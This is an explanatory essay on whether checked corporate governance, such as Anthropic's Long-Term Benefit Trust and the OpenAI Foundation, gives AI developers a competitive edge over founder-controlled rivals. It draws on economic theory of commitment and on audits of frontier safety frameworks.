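# Checked governance as a competitive advantage for AI developers

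## What checked governance is and why it might help a developer compete

Under checked governance, people independent of a company's founders and executives can block its decisions, or can choose and remove its directors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two leading AI developers that have a version of it. Three of their American rivals have founder control, meaning that the founders hold enough votes to decide shareholder matters, usually through special shares. These rivals are Meta, Google and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in early 2026.

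Some people argue that outside checks slow a company down, and that a founder who can decide alone will get to the customers, chips and money first. Others argue that checks make a company easier to trust, and that this trust is worth more than the lost speed. Both kinds of company went public in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

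### Boards, shares and votes

A company's board of directors picks and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everybody else. The board usually answers to the stockholders. When Anthropic announced its own unusual structure in 2023, it noted that stockholders elect directors and can remove them, that they can sue directors who neglect their duties, and that companies often pay directors in stock, so directors gain when stockholders gain. Whoever controls the election of directors therefore indirectly controls who runs the company.

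An independent director does not work for the company and has no tie to it, such as a large contract, that would bias their judgement. Stock exchanges normally require a majority of such directors on a listed company's board. But these directors can still depend on management for their seats. Most of Meta's directors are outsiders, for example, yet Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any of them. A board can act as a real check only if management does not control who appoints and removes its directors.

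Founders usually get their power from special share classes. Shares ordinarily carry one vote each, but dual-class stock lets a company sell most of its shares to the public while a small group keeps most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries, the proportion rose to 41%, from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

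A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file before selling shares to the public. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the practical difference to the Associated Press using Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also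 have weighed interests other than the shareholders'.

The public benefit corporation form gives directors room to act, but it gives nobody outside the company power over them, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as its reason for wanting something more than the legal form. A public benefit corporation with a controlling founder and no other safeguard would not count as checked.

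The term "controlled company" also causes confusion, because it covers both Meta, which answers to its founder, and Anthropic, where a majority of the board answers to outsiders. Under the rules of the Nasdaq exchange, a controlled company is one in which a single person, group or organisation holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Nasdaq excuses such companies from several requirements, including an independent committee to nominate directors. Meta qualifies because of Zuckerberg's votes. Anthropic qualifies because of its trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report, and it has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

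### Who chooses the directors at each developer

| Developer | Who elects and removes directors | Founder control | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust: four of seven. Founders' majority vote: the other three | Yes, on general votes, since November 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit: all | No | Yes, since October 2025 |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes decide | Yes | No |
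| SpaceX, with xAI | Shareholders; Elon Musk's extra votes decide | Yes | No |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders; the extra votes of Larry Page and Sergey Brin decide when the two agree | Yes | No |

Anthropic's arrangement is by far the most complicated. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits and no vote in general shareholder decisions, and uses it mainly to elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. The four trustees at the listing were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman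 Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. According to the S-1, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do not approve models or prices, but influence the company through the directors they pick, their advice, and a right to advance notice of certain large steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

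The trust's share of the board grew in stages. Under the original design, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. The board then had three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, so the trust had no majority, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

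The founders' special votes are newer. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and outside investors with preferred stock elected one. When the plan emerged, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that it would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time. The votes come from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven co-founders formed. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including elections for the three board seats that the trust does not fill, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by selling more stock. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Unlike the trust's share, which has no end date, the founders' share lapses once their group has had fewer than three founders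 for 90 days.

Buyers of the public Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote on a few special matters. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these shares let the founders and staff together overrule the trust. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest business partners, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but they cannot vote out directors because their Class N stock has no vote unless the law requires one.

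OpenAI's structure is simpler on paper. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. The Foundation owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors, under terms OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general. The same terms let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The weak point is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made some allowance for this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on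 the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the company's.

No outside body appoints a director at the other three developers, Meta, SpaceX and Google. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares at Meta. Musk has a similar hold on SpaceX. Page and Brin have long held a narrow majority of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each, but they gave up their executive posts in 2019. Google's chief executive therefore answers to them, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk each run the company they control.

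Anthropic is now both a checked company and a founder-controlled one, so the five companies do not divide neatly into two groups. Outsiders pick most of Anthropic's board, and its founders win any general vote. Customers and recruits who judged its governance in 2024 or 2025 were judging a different arrangement, in which the founders had no special votes and the trust had not yet filled most of the board. Independence is also a matter of degree at both checked developers. Anthropic's board, which then included two founders, chose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

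### Structure, promises, practice and reputation

Talk of a "responsible" AI company tends to run together four things that can exist without one another.

Governance structure is who holds the powers just described to appoint, remove and block. Published commitments are what a company has said it will do. The most important are frontier safety frameworks, which state what dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Safety practice is what staff actually do, such as the tests they run and the releases they delay. Reputation for safety is what customers, officials and job applicants believe about the company, rightly or wrongly.

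Companies can make safety commitments without checked governance, as Google, Meta and xAI did when they published safety frameworks under founder control. Such commitments may have no legal force, like the motto "Don't Be Evil" that Google included in the prospectus for its 2004 listing. Even a strong governance structure may rarely affect everyday decisions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the committee can halt the release. Frazier could find no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions must go to the board. Outsiders can seldom see how these arrangements work from day to day, and Aprill complains that the companies are not required to disclose much.

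Evidence that safety practice helps sales is not necessarily evidence that checked governance does. Suppose a bank buys Claude because its engineers found that the model leaks less confidential data. The bank has paid for safety practice. It may never have heard of the trust, and might have bought the same model from Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls. The sale would support the case for checked governance if the trust made Anthropic's commitments harder to drop, the commitments improved what the staff did, and the bank noticed the improvement and bought for that reason. It would also support the case if the bank valued the structure directly, as a guarantee of how the company will behave in five years' time. Much of what people say about safety and sales leaves out the structure's contribution.

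### The handicap argument and the reply

The case against checks begins with the risk that they slow a developer down. Developers release new models within weeks of one another, so a company that stops to satisfy an outside board risks arriving second. Anthropic has conceded part of this. It phased in the trust's powers because it thought a young company often works best with "streamlined governance and not too many stakeholders". It also said the trust is meant, for example, to ensure that leaders examine future models for catastrophic risks and don't put being first to market above everything else. A trust that did this would at some point delay Anthropic. The delay could be serious, since Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI systems to improve their successors.

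The second part of the case concerns money. An AI developer needs enormous sums for computing power, and investors may pay less for shares in a company that promises to weigh their returns against the good of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised this possibility months before the listing, and treated Anthropic's legal status as a bigger issue than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The argument combines two complaints, one about shareholders' limited power over the board and one about the public purpose or the trust. Shareholders have just as little power at Meta, so if investors mark down Anthropic for ignoring their votes, they ought to mark down founder-controlled companies too. Only the part of the discount that comes from the public purpose or the trust would put Anthropic at a disadvantage against those rivals.

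The reply is that checks bring in more than they cost, and it has several versions, one for each group with which a developer deals:

- Business and government customers build their own systems around a supplier's model and find it costly to leave. They may prefer a supplier whose management cannot easily change the rules on data, safety or acceptable use once they depend on it.
- Regulators may give more freedom, or more of a hearing, to a company whose promises somebody other than the chief executive can enforce.
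- Researchers who worry about the technology may join a checked company, stay longer, or accept less money.
- Investors may see protection against a reckless founder and lend or invest on better terms.
- In bargaining, a manager who cannot give way, because a board or a binding rule forbids it, may get a better deal than one who merely does not want to.

Few people have made the whole argument in public, and those who come nearest have a stake in it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that public benefit and commercial success are "often strongly synergistic", but it mostly explained how success helps the mission. Revenue pays for the large models its safety researchers study, and a company with a strong market position can press competitors to copy its precautions, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". This explains why a safety-minded company would want sales, but not why a trust would produce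 them. Neil Mehta, whose firm Greenoaks invests in Anthropic, came closer to the claim about staff in a funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's state investor. He said that the best researchers work at Anthropic with rare clarity of purpose, and that culture, mission and commercial momentum reinforce one another. But he was praising the company's mission, which a company under its founder's full control could also have.

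### Three tests

Evidence for the reply has to pass three tests, and a good deal of it fails at the second.

There is a benefit only if someone has done something that helped the developer, such as signing a contract, taking a job, accepting a lower return or granting a permission. Approval in an opinion poll is weaker evidence because respondents give up nothing by expressing it.

It is hard to tell whether checked governance helps a company compete because of confounding, in which another factor explains the apparent effect. Anthropic raised more in its listing than SpaceX did, but the two companies sell different things, and Anthropic's models were among the best in the world. Confounding also weakens the evidence for the handicap argument. Ritter found that technology companies with dual-class stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the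 market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can insist on extra votes when investors badly want the shares, so the most promising companies would tend to end up under founder control even if it did nothing for them. Better evidence comes from experiments, or from natural experiments, which are real events that change one factor sharply enough for its effects to be visible.

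*Does the benefit last when the check becomes costly?* Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges" when public benefit and profit collide. She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their safeguards as they lose business to open Chinese models that answer almost anything. Ordinary sales figures are weak evidence on this question. Anthropic expects its trust to matter only in rare and extreme decisions, not everyday commercial ones, so in a normal quarter the check costs the company almost nothing and customers' loyalty isn't tested. A fair test would be a quarter in which the directors held back a model while a rival shipped one as good. Anthropic appears reluctant to face that test alone. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever others do, but its other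 proposals for pacing frontier development depend on the whole industry joining in.

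## Economic theory on when binding oneself pays

A company gives something up when it restricts its own choices, so it can benefit only if the restriction changes what somebody else does. Economists have described two ways this might happen. A negotiator who cannot give way may get a larger share of a deal, and a seller who cannot exploit its customers later may win business they would otherwise refuse. The first gain comes at the other side's expense, but the second can leave both sides better off because it makes a deal possible. Oliver Williamson (1983) distinguished the two in *Credible Commitments*. He used "commitment" only for acts that support an exchange and "threat" for efforts to get ahead of a rival, and he thought economists had neglected commitments.

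### Bargaining with tied hands

As a graduate student, Thomas Schelling had the idea that binding oneself can help in bargaining. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it at work continually, as he later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. His essay on the idea became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

The main example in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" doesn't help him, because the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, so he would walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000.

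In another version of the story, the buyer is an agent whose directors have authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A chief executive who tells a customer that the board will not allow something is in a similar position, but a founder who can replace the directors cannot credibly say this. But Schelling thought that a truly obstinate person bargains well without any such constraint, so a founder with a reputation for never backing down may not need one.

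Binding oneself can also deter pressure, because others have less reason to press someone who cannot give them what they want. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and a rule at Yale that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it.

The tactic can fail in several ways. A commitment the other side does not know about is what Schelling calls a "needless surrender of flexibility". The other side may also find a way to undo the commitment. The seller of the house could look for the person who took the bet and offer him a modest sum to cancel it, so the buyer needs a third party who is hard to reach or has no reason to agree. A rule that leaves room for judgement also weakens the commitment, because the other side will expect the judgement to go its way once a deal is at stake.

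Committing to a demand also risks ending with no deal. The other side may have made a binding commitment of its own, may not believe the commitment, or may have a better offer elsewhere. Suppose two companies have 100 to divide, so an even split would give each 50, and one commits itself to taking 70. If talks break down with probability *q*, leaving both with nothing, the committed company's expected share is 70 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 50 only if *q* is below about 29%. Insisting on 90 would still beat an even split at breakdown risks of up to 44%, but it leaves the other side only 10 and so makes breakdown more likely.

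If breakdown also brings a penalty of 100, the company expects 70 × (1 − *q*) − 100*q*, and insisting on 70 is worthwhile only if *q* is below 2 in 17, or about 12%. Such penalties arise when the other side can do more than walk away, as the US government could in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A commitment that is sensible with an ordinary customer can therefore be reckless with a powerful one.

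A breakdown in bargaining can be temporary. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds on Schelling's essay with a formal model in which people can back down, but suffer a penalty for it. They either agree at once or make incompatible demands and lose time before someone concedes and takes the penalty. Such a delay is serious in a race between AI developers.

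### Customers who fear hold-up

Customers who build their systems around one developer's model are exposed to hold-up, in which the developer worsens the terms once they have made an investment they cannot recover. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) saw two remedies, common ownership and a contract. A bank is not going to buy an AI developer, but it can write a contract. Long contracts have gaps, however. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, quotes a 32-year coal supply agreement in which the parties admitted in advance that they had probably left things out, and undertook to spend 60 days trying to resolve any resulting hardship before going to arbitration. Nobody can specify now what a fair usage policy for an AI model will be in five years, so it matters to the customer who will have the power to decide.

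A simple example shows how much a customer's confidence in the developer's terms might matter. Suppose that building on a model costs the customer 40, excluding the developer's fees. The finished system yields 100 if the developer's terms hold and 20 if they worsen. A customer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the terms will hold expects a yield of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. Subtracting the building cost leaves 28, the most the customer will pay the developer. At 80%, the expected yield is 84 and the most the customer will pay is 44. Below 25%, the customer would not build even if the model were free.

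A check that raises the customer's belief from 60% to 80% is therefore worth up to 16 per customer. A better model can outweigh this advantage. If a founder-controlled rival offered a model worth 20 more to the customer whether or not the terms held, the customer would choose the rival at the same price, despite the extra risk.

The developer also doesn't keep the whole 16, because the check stops it from making some profitable changes. If worsening the terms would bring the developer 50, and the check actually cuts the chance of this from 40% to 20%, the developer gives up 0.2 × 50 = 10 and comes out 6 ahead, before other costs such as late releases. If worsening the terms would bring in 80, the same amount the customer loses, the developer would give up 16 and gain nothing overall. A developer therefore benefits from binding itself when the forbidden change would hurt customers more than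 it would help the developer. Training on customers' confidential data or withdrawing a model at short notice might be such a change. A price rise only moves money from customers to the developer, so a promise not to raise prices is worth making mainly when customers would otherwise be too afraid to build at all.

The developer gains from the check only if the customer knows about it. If the customer cannot observe it, their belief stays at 60%, they still pay at most 28, and the developer has given up 10 for nothing.

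Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, analysed a company with a monopoly on a new product. The company cannot guarantee low prices to customers once they have paid to set themselves up to use it, and customers who foresee this hold back. The company can earn more by committing in advance to competition, for example by licensing a second supplier. But this holds only when setup costs are large. When they are small, the company can typically earn as much without any commitment about prices, plausibly because a low introductory price can make up for a small loss later. To make up for a large loss, the company might have to pay people to sign up.

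For AI developers, this means that a check is worth little to a programmer who can switch from Claude to a rival in an afternoon, and more to a hospital that has spent two years connecting a model to its records. It also means that a developer can reassure customers without giving outsiders any power over its board. For example, it could publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that other companies can run the model whatever the developer does next.

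### Hostages

Williamson proposed to deal with broken promises through hostages, meaning something valuable that a party loses if it goes back on a deal. In his main model, the supplier invests first and the buyer may cancel. The roles are reversed in AI, but the same reasoning applies.

Suppose a supplier must spend 15 on equipment that is useless for anyone else, and then 20 to make the product. When it buys the equipment, nobody knows what the product will be worth to the buyer, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the buyer can cancel freely, the supplier must charge 50 to break even, because the buyer takes delivery half the time and a margin of 30 on half the orders just covers the 15. Now suppose the buyer agrees to pay 15 if it cancels. The supplier then recovers its investment either way and can charge 35. The buyer's expected gain rises from 12.5 to 17, after cancellation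 payments. The supplier breaks even in both cases, so the buyer gets the whole benefit of binding itself.

Whoever holds a hostage may find a pretext to keep it. Williamson advises a king with two daughters he loves equally to send the ugly one as a hostage, presumably because the captor will be less tempted to keep her. Financially disinterested trustees make sense for a similar reason. Anthropic's trustees cannot enrich themselves by using their votes against management, as a large customer or a competitor with the same votes might. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an incomplete hostage, because the customer receives no payment from it if the terms worsen, whereas Williamson's supplier gets its 15.

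People may also ask for restrictions on themselves. Williamson imagines independent businesses that trade under one brand and sell to travellers. Each saves money by cutting quality, but the damage to the brand falls on all of them, so they would benefit from voluntarily hiring an inspector and putting up hostages. Founders who distrust their successors, or one another, could want an outside check for a similar reason, even if no customer had asked for it.

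### Quality that buyers cannot see

Customers notice hold-up when it happens, but in other cases they may never find out whether they got what they paid for. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, considers such cases. For example, a donor who pays an organisation to feed people in a distant country cannot check that the food arrived, and an owner seeking profit could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit cannot distribute its surplus to the people who control it, so they have less to gain by cheating, and the donor has more reason to trust them. Hansmann offered a similar explanation for nonprofit nursing homes and nurseries. However, he also recognised that a nonprofit cannot raise money by selling shares, and that its managers have less reason to cut costs because they cannot keep the savings.

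Business customers of AI developers share some of the donor's difficulty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites commentators who say the risks are extremely hard for these customers to evaluate because AI systems are complex, change quickly and are trained on data that is kept secret. But Hansmann's remedy fits the checked developers only loosely, because the OpenAI Foundation controls a company whose outside shareholders expect a return, and the founders and staff who make everyday decisions at Anthropic own shares. Customers are safer only if the disinterested people at the top actually restrain those below them who stand to profit.

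A customer might also treat the check as evidence about the people who accepted it. The economist Michael Spence set out the condition for this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, and they can learn something from a degree only if it is harder or more expensive for a less able person to get. Suppose that a reputation for keeping its terms would earn a developer 16 per customer. Accepting a trust costs an honest developer 5, in delays and legal work, and costs a developer that means to break its terms 50, in gains it can no longer take. Only the honest developer will accept the trust, so its existence is evidence of honesty. If the trust cost both developers 5, both would accept it and customers would learn nothing from it. The same is true of a blog post about responsibility, which costs either developer almost nothing.

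A governance check can serve as evidence of the founders' good intentions and as a restraint on whoever runs the company. It loses its value as evidence when the founders leave, but it may be most valuable as a restraint then, because strangers are running the company.

### Three conditions for an advantage

A check gives a developer an advantage only if the other party can see it working. The customer example and the house example both fail without this. A customer can read a company's charter and still not know whether the trustees ever question a decision. Schelling noticed that when people cannot observe what they care about, they tie the bargain to something they can observe, as when a company pays its sales staff for sales because it cannot measure effort. A developer could commit to publishing test results or an auditor's findings, which might persuade a customer more than the existence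 of trustees does.

*The check must be hard to undo.* Suppose that a check would raise the chance of the terms holding from 60% to 80% if it lasted, but customers see an even chance that management would drop it when it became inconvenient. They then put the chance of the terms holding at only 70%, and the check is worth 8 instead of 16. Whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments are firm enough depends on the details of their charters and contracts. Firmness also has drawbacks, because the company cannot drop a bad rule or back down when negotiations are about to fail.

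*The other side must value what the check protects.* An advertiser who cares only about price will pay nothing extra for trustees who protect confidential data. Meeting all three conditions produces a benefit, but the developer gains overall only if that benefit is worth more than the profitable changes it gives up and the deals it loses.

### Precautions against rare catastrophes

The last condition is the hardest for Anthropic's trust to meet, at least with customers, because the trust is meant largely to guard against catastrophic risks. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that precautions against such risks bring no substantial or reliable competitive advantage. Catastrophes are rare and uncertain, and many of the victims would not be the developer's customers. Customers do suffer from everyday errors, so a developer that stopped its models from making things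 up would attract more of them.

The customer example supports this. If a check halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the catastrophe would destroy the customer's entire 100, the customer should pay 0.1 a year for the check, compared with 16 for reliable terms. Some customers would not pay even that, because people often treat very small probabilities as zero, though they sometimes exaggerate them.

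A careful developer may lose the benefit of its care if a competitor has an accident. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Trout expects an AI disaster to have the same effect, which would give each developer a reason to leave the precautions to its competitors.

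Trout's evidence of neglect comes from developers' behaviour. It includes reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman systems. Customers' unwillingness to pay for such precautions would explain this neglect, but so could a race for market share, even if customers paid a little for them, so the evidence does not settle what customers value. It is even weaker evidence about officials, who are supposed to act for the strangers a catastrophe would hurt, or about researchers who fear a catastrophe and can choose where to work.

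Customers might still reward the precautions indirectly, by taking them as a sign of general care. They may reason that if a developer lets outsiders question it about catastrophes, it is probably careful with their data too. Even a weak inference would matter, because in the customer example each percentage point of belief that the terms will hold is worth 0.8, eight times the direct protection against catastrophe. The models that Trout surveys also suggest that a company's reputation can often substitute for missing information about its products, though less effectively as competition increases.

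By Spence's condition, a developer's precautions against catastrophe are evidence of its ordinary reliability only if they cost careless developers more than careful ones. They may if the same managers and habits govern both kinds of safety, but not if a developer can set up a separate team for catastrophic risks and run the rest of the business carelessly. Customers also have more direct ways to judge ordinary reliability, such as published error rates and their own trials. Where those are not enough, insurers have begun to sell cover for losses from small and medium-sized AI failures, and some developers promise to pay customers' legal costs in copyright cases. A founder-controlled developer can offer the same guarantees, and a customer with a written guarantee has less need to infer reliability from the composition of the board.

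## How binding the developers' commitments are

A check is worth less to customers if management can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their frontier safety frameworks themselves. Their charters and their agreements with outsiders are harder to change, though not impossible.

### Audits of the safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, audited twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. They drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups. A framework scored 0% for a practice it never mentioned, and a firm promise ("we will") scored more than a loose one ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

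| Developer | Overall score | Risk governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |

The risk governance score makes up a quarter of the total. It covers who makes decisions about risk, who can challenge them, who audits them and what the board sees. Anthropic's framework scored 49% on this part and 34% overall, the highest total of the twelve frameworks. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

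The two checked developers came first and second overall. The three founder-controlled developers scored lower on governance than Microsoft and Amazon, whose founders do not hold a majority of the votes. This fits the idea that outside checks produce firmer promises, but the scores partly measure the checks themselves. OpenAI got 90% on board oversight because a board committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them, and Anthropic got credit for sending its test results to the trust. G42, an Emirati company, beat OpenAI on governance with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. The ranking also depends on the method. AI Lab Watch, whose ratings cover more than the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

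Companies don't always do what their frameworks promise. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. In the audit by Stelling and colleagues, a careless developer with a thorough document would score higher than a careful one that publishes little. They also gave credit for having a process without judging whether it was good.

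Most of the frameworks leave the largest decisions to management's discretion. They use phrases such as "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has a veto. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, conclude that outsiders at most developers can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They consider a power to stop unproven until someone has used or tested it.

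The law makes developers' commitments slightly more binding. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated developers' voluntary commitments the weakest of six ways of governing AI, which also included medical device regulation and court oversight of sentencing software, but the ratings are one person's judgement.

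### Ways around Anthropic's trust

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. loops inferred that any way of removing the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. The trust's designers had described such a way in a 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust, and the required majority grows over time because the need for commitment increases as the technology becomes more powerful.

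The designers' article omitted the terms customers would need to judge how strong the trust is. If the founders' new votes count towards the majority required to remove the trust, nobody can reach that majority without the founders, because everyone else together has only 49.9%. If those votes do not count, outside investors might be able to remove the trust over the founders' objections. The trust also appears to be a party to a separate voting agreement, also unpublished in October, which might restrict whom it can appoint.

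Employees and founders together can also overrule the trustees, so certain disputes can end in a staff vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described employees' new Class E shares as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Management sets employees' pay and many of them own stock, which gives them a personal interest in the outcome, but some joined because of the company's mission and might side with the trustees. A staff vote may reassure customers who worry about pressure from investors more than those who worry about Anthropic's own managers.

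Anthropic can also amend its charter, as it did to create the founders' votes. In September 2026 it asked shareholders to approve the new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Customers who had chosen Claude partly for its governance had no say. The change did not affect the trust's board seats, and another amendment might meet more resistance. Delaware law normally requires both the board and the stockholders to approve an amendment, so the founders would need votes from some of the trust's directors whenever the trust has filled all its seats.

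According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. These provisions are a weak safeguard on their own because the law does not specify how much weight directors should give to profit and how much to other interests. Directors could delay a dangerous model to protect the public, or release it because the revenue would fund safety research, and defend either decision as serving humanity. Anthropic used an argument similar to the one for release when it changed its safety policy in 2026.

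### The OpenAI Foundation's hold

OpenAI's management agreed on the Foundation's powers with California's attorney general, so it cannot drop them as easily as it can rewrite a policy. It would have to persuade the attorney general or risk a lawsuit. This resembles the bet in Schelling's house example, which works best when the other party has no reason to cancel it. But Californians elect their attorney general, and a future one may care less about enforcing the terms.

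The Foundation could also keep all its powers and choose not to use them. The overlap between the two boards gives it one reason to hesitate. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, it also has a stake in the business it oversees, so a delay that reduced the company's value would leave it with less money for its charitable work.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise that the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities.

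The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic first put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, and that month it also decided that their security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders.

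On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise altogether. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on its models' risks, along with a list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case for their own models, it will delay until its precautions match theirs. But it has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is level with it, which is when a pause would hurt it the most.

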